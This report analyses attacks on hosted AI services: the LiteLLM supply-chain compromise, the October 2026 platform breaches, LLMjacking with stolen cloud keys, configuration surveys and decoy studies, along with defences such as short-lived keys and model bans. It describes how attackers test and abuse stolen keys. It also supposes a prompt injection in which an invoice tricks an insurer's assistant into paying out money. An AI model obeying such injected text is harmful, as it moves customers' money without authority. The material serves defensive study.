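Attackers have also tampered with LiteLLM itself. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP got malicious versions published on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. The security company Hudson Rock later linked a 153-gigabyte stolen archive from that attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

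LiteLLM, a gateway to AI models, was hit by its second supply chain attack of 2026 on October 21. The malicious version 1.107.0 was available on PyPI for less than two hours, and container images with the same code for about two and a half, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The malware stole cloud logins and AI keys, and looked in the gateway's database for more. It ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, so a company that installed it has to replace its credentials as well as the software.

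The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the project's later analysis, which traced the attack to an exposed master key rather than the recently patched flaw the project had first suspected. On May 27, someone accidentally published the key, which gave access to one of the project's systems. The team noticed and marked it for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the system and take a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, then obtained the tokens of two engineers.

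Releases had required approval from an account tied to a particular device. That week, the project had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

PyPI recorded about 49,000 downloads, but automated systems may download the same package many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of victims. The attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials for access to models within about four and a half hours.

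### The platform breaches of October 2026

Developer platforms also hold many customers' keys in one place. They run customers' programs and store the passwords and keys those programs need, usually as environment variables. If the insurer hosted its assistant on such a platform, the platform would hold the insurer's Bedrock key, and a single break-in could expose the keys of every customer.

*"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine companies that disclosed incidents in October. Read and McCarthy work for Wiz, a cloud security company.

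| Company | Date in October | Cause or explanation the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 | Access to credentials |
| Andromeda | 9 | Part of an "industry-wide attack" |
| Zeabur | 14 | Access to credentials |
| Lightning AI | 15 | Access to credentials |
| OpenCode | 16–17 | An old system |
| Railway | 20 | An attacker gained extra rights in the systems that build customers' software |
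| Warp | 23 | An outside supplier |
| CommandCode | 28 | An attempt at distillation |
| Northflank | 30 | None listed |

By November 3, Wiz had added Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack. Most of the companies were still investigating, so these explanations may change. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or supplier behind all the breaches, but several of the attackers looked for stored keys that gave access to AI. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs of a swarm of AI agents. OpenCode also blamed distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Distillation requires many answers, so it adds to the demand for stolen access.

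Zeabur is closing because of the incident. Some OpenCode users reported bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars on social media.

Wiz also traced two companies' stolen AWS keys to one of the breached platforms. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested each key with a single request from a home internet connection, as part of a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. For the next few days, each key was used for only 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to confirm that it still worked.

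On the fourth day, the holder of one key tried a long list of models, and all of them worked except Claude Fable. About 800,000 calls followed over thirty hours, until someone dealt with the key. Around 90% of the calls succeeded, and three-quarters of the successful ones went to Claude Opus models. The key's policy allowed AWS to send requests to any region, which spread the load, so rate limits blocked only about 6% of the calls.

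| Case | Calls | Time | Average rate | Reported charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, Jet Night | Over 500,000 | Under 8 hours | 17 a second | Nearly $1 million |
| CrowdStrike, May 2026 | Nearly 200,000 | 2 minutes | About 1,700 a second | None given |
| Wiz, October 2026 | About 800,000 | 30 hours | 7 a second | None given |

An alarm set to detect CrowdStrike's flood could easily have missed the Wiz case, which involved four times as many calls.

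### Short-lived keys and bans on unused models

A credential that expires after an hour would have prevented the flood in the Wiz case, because the thief waited four days. It would also have stopped the LiteLLM attack, which relied on a master key that had been public for more than four months. Dan Moore of the identity company FusionAuth recommends short-lived credentials, limited to the models a program needs, in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*.

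Short-lived credentials would have done less against the attacker Sysdig observed, who became an administrator in only eight minutes. An intruder who controls the insurer's machine can also keep requesting new credentials from the metadata service. An administrator can create long-lived keys, so a company that moves to short-lived credentials should also forbid long-lived keys across the organisation.

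An organisation-wide ban on unused models works even after an intruder becomes an administrator of one member account. AWS calls such a rule a service control policy, and it limits what every identity in a member account can do, whatever permissions that account grants. The account in Sysdig's case was a member account, so if its owner had banned the models nobody used, the attacker could not have run them without also taking over the account that manages the organisation. Brucato and Clark recommend such a ban, and AWS publishes an example policy.

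Banning models the insurer doesn't need is probably its cheapest remedy, since its assistant needs one or two models in one region and most of its accounts need none. A thief with the assistant's key could still run the assistant's model, but would have much less to sell with access to only one cheap model.

Restricting regions also lowers the highest possible bill. Sysdig's calculation works for any company. If q is the number of tokens a minute that the quota allows in each region, p the price per token and R the number of regions, the worst day costs

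q × p × 1,440 × R.

An insurer that blocks three of four regions cuts this to a quarter, if it also blocks routing between regions. Intruders sometimes ask the provider for a higher quota, so a quota request that nobody at the insurer made should raise an alarm.

### Spending caps and late billing data

Many so-called spending limits only send a warning. Even a limit that automatically cuts off access can act too late, because cloud providers compile cost data in batches, typically hours after the use. If the attacker spends r dollars an hour, the data arrives d hours late and the company takes t hours to react, then the extra loss after the bill crosses the limit is about

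r × (d + t).

The victim in the Jet Night case was losing about $125,000 an hour. With a delay of eight hours, even a $1,000 limit would have had no effect until the attack was over. If the victim had instead counted calls or tokens in real time and cancelled the key within ten minutes of the alarm, it would have lost about $21,000 in those ten minutes.

A cap therefore needs to count use before the bill arrives. A gateway can add up tokens and refuse requests above a daily total. The insurer must then allow only the gateway to call the models, because a thief with an ordinary AWS key would otherwise call Bedrock directly and avoid the cap. A strict cap also lets attackers shut the assistant down by using up the allowance early in the day. Separate caps for each application would at least keep a thief with the parking agent's key from stopping claims.

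### Alerts for changes as well as volume

Thieves deliberately keep their first checks of a stolen key small, so an alert for high volume catches only the last stage of the theft. Changes in how a key is used are more informative. If a key has run one model from an insurer's servers for a year, an alarm should go off the first time it runs another model, or runs any model from a home internet connection. Mandiant first advises defenders to watch for changes to AI accounts and services, because intruders had turned on AI services in several of its cases.

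Such alerts need careful setup. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* explains that the AWS activity log records calls to models as read-only events, so an investigator who filters the log to show only changes won't see them. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, looks for unusual use of models, but customers need to make sure somebody reads its warnings.

Nuth (2026), in *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, recommends sending cost alerts to the security team as well, because a surprise $20,000 bill for Bedrock is a security incident. Nuth, who works for the security company Tenable, says some organisations learn of the problem from the bill before any security alarm goes off. Billing data arrives late, so those organisations need better alarms.

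Turning on the prompt log may deter some thieves. The resale software that Sysdig found in 2024 avoided AWS keys from accounts with logging, and the attacker in 2025 checked that logging was off before running any models. The insurer can also use the log after a theft to see what the thieves asked for, though the log also stores details of the insurer's own customers.

### What the cases leave out

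Mandiant investigates break-ins for companies that call it, and CrowdStrike sees its own customers, so neither can say what share of all companies suffer LLMjacking. Their cases can't be treated as separate incidents and added up, because the same resellers may have been behind several of them. Both firms also sell protection against the attacks, which gives them a reason to publish the most alarming ones. The dollar figures are amounts charged, and a cloud provider may later waive part of a fraudulent bill.

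Small thefts are probably almost entirely missing from incident reports. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that an attacker who doesn't automate very heavy use might go unnoticed. If a company spends $5,000 a day on models and a thief adds $50, the bill rises by 1%, less than it would change in an ordinary week. Over a year, the thief would take about $18,000. According to LB.ua, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said that companies are only beginning to work out how much AI they will use, so they don't yet know what a normal bill looks like.

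Other evidence fills some of these gaps. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that researchers found a resale market offering discounts of 40% to 60% through decoy systems they had set up. By planting secrets in its own prompts, Dragos found three hosts that didn't know they had lost data.

The losses in these reports came from stolen credentials, exposed gateways and breached platforms. None came from prompt injection, but that doesn't show that injection is rare. A company that receives a $1 million bill will investigate it. If a plumber's invoice tricked an insurer's assistant into paying out $250, the payment records would show an ordinary refund under the assistant's own role, and the insurer would have no reason to investigate.

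## Surveys of customer settings and decoy systems

Incident reports cover only companies that intruders have already breached. Security companies scan their customers' cloud accounts to find out how common dangerous settings are among other companies. Researchers learn how often intruders look for such settings by putting decoy systems online and recording what happens to them.

### Settings in real cloud accounts

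Four security companies publish the main counts. Their software already reads customers' settings, so they don't have to rely on what administrators remember.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) is the newest survey and covers thousands of organisations in September 2026. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) uses data from the second quarter of 2026 and, according to Woo's *2026 State of AI Security* (2026), covers more than 1,200 organisations. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) uses data from April to October 2025, except for its AI findings, which include data up to December. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) uses data from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments in 2025.

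The best figure for storage buckets comes from an earlier Tenable report, quoted in AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025).

| Setting | Share | Measured among | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one over-broad role that AWS's AI services can use | 18% | Organisations | Tenable |
| The same, with critical excess permissions | 13% | Organisations | Tenable |
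| At least one AI credential in an insecure place | 29.5% | Organisations that have adopted AI | Woo |
| OpenAI keys in an insecure place | 28.4% | OpenAI users | Orca Security |
| Anthropic keys in an insecure place | 40% | Users of Anthropic's developer kit | Orca Security |
| Long-lived Bedrock keys | 17% | Bedrock users | Datadog |
| Long-lived Gemini keys | Nearly half | Gemini users | Datadog |
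| Login by key instead of a managed identity | 94% | Azure OpenAI deployments | Orca Security |
| No guardrail configured | 57% | Bedrock users | Orca Security |
| At least one training bucket without the block on public access | 14.3% | Organisations with Bedrock training buckets | AWSInsider |

There seems to be no published survey of how many Bedrock customers have turned on the prompt log, which AWS leaves off by default.

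Several of these percentages make the problem look worse than it is. Tenable's 18% is the share of organisations with at least one over-broad role, and larger organisations are more likely to have one because they have more roles. If one role in a hundred is too broad and the mistakes are independent, a company with 20 roles has an 18% chance of having at least one such role, and a company with 200 has an 87% chance. Tenable also found that 70% of the roles for Bedrock agents were inactive. The insurer could delete such roles without breaking anything, so this is one of the easier problems to fix.

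The figures for keys cover several different conditions. Microsoft creates long-lived keys automatically with each Foundry resource, and Datadog found that 97% of organisations on Azure leave them in place, but those keys have not necessarily leaked. Keys in the places Orca calls "insecure" are closer to a leak, though a key in a private code repository is still much safer than one in a public repository. Orca's own figures are also inconsistent. TechIntelPro's *Orca Security Report Reveals Widespread AI Credential Leaks and Persistent Log4Shell Exposure* (2026) reports Orca's April finding that 41.88% of production organisations had leaked AI or machine-learning credentials. Orca's July figure was lower, at 29.5% of a narrower group, so the two reports must define a leaked credential differently.

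Old credentials outside the AI services are also a risk, because an ordinary AWS access key can often run models. According to Datadog, 30% of AWS user identities have access keys more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. *Tenable warns of widening AI exposure gap in cloud* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 65% of organisations had cloud credentials they no longer used or had never replaced, and 17% of the unused credentials carried critical administrator rights.

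Orca found that 57% of the Bedrock users in its sample have no guardrail. This finding is harder to dismiss because Unit 42's attacks on a sample Bedrock application stopped working once the researchers switched the guardrail on. Some of the users without one may filter text in their own software, or use models only where they receive no text from outsiders.

The bucket figure refers to buckets without Amazon's Block Public Access setting, which overrides any rule that would make a bucket public. Without the setting, a bucket becomes public only if someone also writes such a rule. Tenable found an overly permissive training bucket at 5% of organisations. Even a public bucket may hold nothing sensitive. In Tenable's wider survey of cloud storage, from October 2024 to March 2025, 9% of publicly accessible storage held sensitive data, according to ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations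 are failing to configure storage effectively* (2025).

Datadog also measured the use of data perimeters, which restrict access to requests from trusted accounts or networks. They make a stolen key much less useful. About 55% of the AWS organisations it examined had some form of data perimeter, up from 40% a year earlier, but most had attached it to individual storage buckets, which doesn't stop a thief from running models. Only 2.3% had built a perimeter with service control policies, which can also block unused models.

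### Whose accounts the companies can see

All four companies sell products that find or fix the problems they count, and each has data only on its own customers. Tenable's article ends by recommending Tenable's software. This commercial interest affects which counts the companies publish and how they word them, though it doesn't make the counts false. Tenable, for instance, describes its 18% figure in one place as the share of organisations with over-broad roles that AI services can use, and in another as the share whose AI services have administrative permissions, which is a stronger claim.

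It isn't clear which way sampling only customers of a security scanner biases the results. These companies may be more careful than average, but they may also be larger, with more roles, keys and buckets to misconfigure, or may have bought the scanner after a security scare.

The four companies disagree on how many organisations use hosted AI. Wiz found managed AI services in at least 81% of cloud environments. Orca found that 51.5% of organisations had adopted AI to build their own applications. Datadog found hosted AI services at 21% of organisations on AWS, 23% on Google Cloud and 16% on Azure. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since "managed AI services" can include far more than renting a foundation model, and Datadog counts each cloud separately. Wiz also uses "environments" and "organisations" interchangeably, although one company can have many environments. The rest presumably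 comes from differences between the companies' customers.

### The same 17% with other denominators

Datadog's 17% for long-lived Bedrock keys is a share of Bedrock users. If all the AWS organisations that use hosted AI in Datadog's sample use Bedrock, the share of all AWS organisations with such a key is

17% × 21% ≈ 3.6%.

Datadog could have accurately written either that one Bedrock customer in six uses a long-lived key or that 96% of AWS customers have no such key, but the two statements would give readers opposite impressions. If Wiz's 81% applied instead of Datadog's 21%, about 14% of AWS customers would have such a key.

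The 17% figure is more relevant to an insurer that already uses Bedrock, because it describes companies in the same position. For estimating how many such keys thieves could find worldwide, the 3.6% figure would be more useful.

Companies sometimes misstate which group a percentage covers when they summarise their own work. Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025) found that 77% of organisations that had set up Vertex AI notebooks had at least one running under an over-broad default identity. Tenable's press release omitted this condition and reported the figure as 77% of organisations. It also reported the 14.3% figure for open training buckets as a share of all organisations using Bedrock, many of which have never trained a model and so have no training bucket.

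### How intruders get into cloud systems generally

Google Cloud publishes figures on how intruders first got into its customers' cloud systems, including many that don't involve AI. *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) covers the second half of 2025, and *Cloud Threat Horizons* (2025) covers the first half.

| Way into Google Cloud customers' systems | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
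|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software the customer runs | 2.9% | 44.5% |
| Weak or missing credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% | 21% |
| Exposed interfaces | 11.8% | 4.9% |

Datadog cites the 44.5% as a figure for the first half of 2026, probably because the edition is titled "H1 2026".

The percentages alone can't establish Google's suggestion that its better protection of credentials pushed attackers towards software flaws. Google says the percentages reflect a subset of what it observed and gives no totals. The smallest sample that would produce all four first-half figures is 34 incidents, 16 of them involving credentials. For the second half, allowing for rounding, it is 81 incidents, 22 of them involving credentials. If those are the real totals, the number of credential break-ins rose while their share fell. Much of the change could then come from a few newly discovered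 flaws in popular software, such as React2Shell, which criminals were exploiting within about two days of its disclosure.

The same edition also reports on cases that Mandiant handled on several companies' clouds and online applications. Intruders got in through identity problems, such as stolen logins and deceived help-desk staff, in 83% of these cases, and through software flaws in 2%. In Google's figures for its own cloud, however, software flaws now appear to be the main danger. The samples probably explain the difference. Google's figures include automated break-ins by people who want to mine cryptocurrency, while a company is more likely to call Mandiant about a serious theft, and intruders went after data in 73% of Mandiant's cloud-related cases.

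Mandiant's breakdown is probably the better guide to the risk to the insurer's rented model, which the insurer reaches with a credential and doesn't have to patch. Google's breakdown is closer to the risk to the insurer's website and gateway, which are ordinary software. Both breakdowns cover only known break-ins, so neither measures how likely a break-in was.

### The key that Permiso left on GitHub

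In 2024, the security company Permiso investigated several organisations whose stolen AWS keys had been used to run models on Bedrock. None had turned on full prompt logging, so nobody could tell what the intruders had asked for. Permiso therefore turned on logging in its own test account and published a key to that account on GitHub.

Someone tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began much later. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* gives the dates.

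| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 25 | Permiso publishes the key; AWS notices and warns Permiso the same day |
| August 1 | AWS restricts the key, but the restriction doesn't cover Bedrock |
| Early August | Intruders make more than 75,000 model calls in two days |
| August 6 | AWS blocks the account from further use of Bedrock |
| October 2 | AWS adds Bedrock functions to its standard restriction for exposed keys |

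Almost all the calls were sexual role-play, apparently from paying customers of a chat service, and a small share involved the sexual abuse of children. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that the bill was $3,500, which is less than five cents a call.

AWS objected that the researchers had "deliberately disregarded security best practices" and ignored its warning. That is true of any decoy, and a real company that cancelled the key on the day of the warning would have avoided almost all of the $3,500 bill, because the heavy use began about 40 days later. But by leaving the key active, Permiso also showed that AWS's restriction on leaked keys did not block access to Bedrock.

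The decoy also drew an unrepresentative sample of intruders. Permiso needed prompt logging to see what they did, but some resellers avoid accounts that have it turned on. The role-play service therefore either didn't check for logging or didn't mind it. More cautious thieves, who may want the models for other purposes, would have avoided the account.

### Pillar's 35,000 sessions

The security company Pillar ran a larger decoy study between December 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), counted 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. It traced part of the activity to silver.inc, a site that resold access to more than 30 AI providers.

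The original post doesn't give the number of days. Cohen and Fogel's fuller report gives it as 40, but 40 days at 972 sessions a day would make 38,880 sessions, not 35,000. The total may be rounded, or the decoys may have been offline for a few days. Cohen and Fogel don't explain the difference, but it is too small to change the conclusion that such systems attract constant attention.

Only some of the 35,000 sessions belong to the resale operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers, which connect agents to tools and data. The fuller report attributes the sessions to "three coordinated threat actors" but says Pillar has not confirmed a connection between the two campaigns. One program can open thousands of sessions, so the session count doesn't show how many attackers there were.

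Pillar's decoys imitated AI systems that companies run themselves and have left open without a login. Bedrock and the other managed services require a credential with every request, so the insurer's rented model is not open in this way. The insurer would instead be exposed through anything it runs alongside the model, such as a gateway or a tool server on a public address. Wiz found MCP servers in 80% of the cloud environments it examined. At least one server faced the internet in 5% of the environments that had them, or about 4% of the total. Some of those servers may require a login.

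Cohen and Fogel argue that the steady volume of traffic confirms deliberate targeting of AI systems rather than opportunistic scanning. Volume alone can't confirm this, because automated scanners probe almost everything on the internet. An ordinary web server placed beside the decoys for comparison would have shown how much of the traffic was aimed at AI systems. Their better evidence is that some visitors asked which models were available and tried placeholder keys that developers use in testing, typically two to eight hours after public scans of the internet had covered the decoys.

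### Why neither method gives the chance of a breach

A decoy measures how often people attack an easy target that they can find. Real systems vary in how easy they are to find, and their owners usually react. A survey measures how many companies have a setting, whether or not anyone ever attacks it. Let S mean that a company has some dangerous setting, and B that it suffers a breach within a year. Then

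P(B) = P(S) × P(B | S) + P(not S) × P(B | not S).

Surveys estimate P(S), at least among one company's customers. Decoys show that attempts are frequent when S holds in an extreme form, which is a reason to think that P(B | S) isn't tiny, but they don't give its value. Most of the companies in Orca's 29.5% didn't post their keys on GitHub, so that figure can't be combined with Permiso's "within minutes" to conclude that intruders will soon hit three in ten companies that use AI.

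Incident reports instead give the share of victims that had the setting, or P(S | B). All of Permiso's victims lacked full prompt logging, but this can't show whether companies without it are more likely to become victims, because the share of all Bedrock customers without it is unknown. If that share were 95%, five victims chosen at random from all customers would all lack full logging 77% of the time.

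To measure P(B | S), someone would have to follow companies with and without a setting for a year and count the breaches in each group. Cloud providers are best placed to do this because they can see every customer's settings and handle disputes over fraudulent bills.
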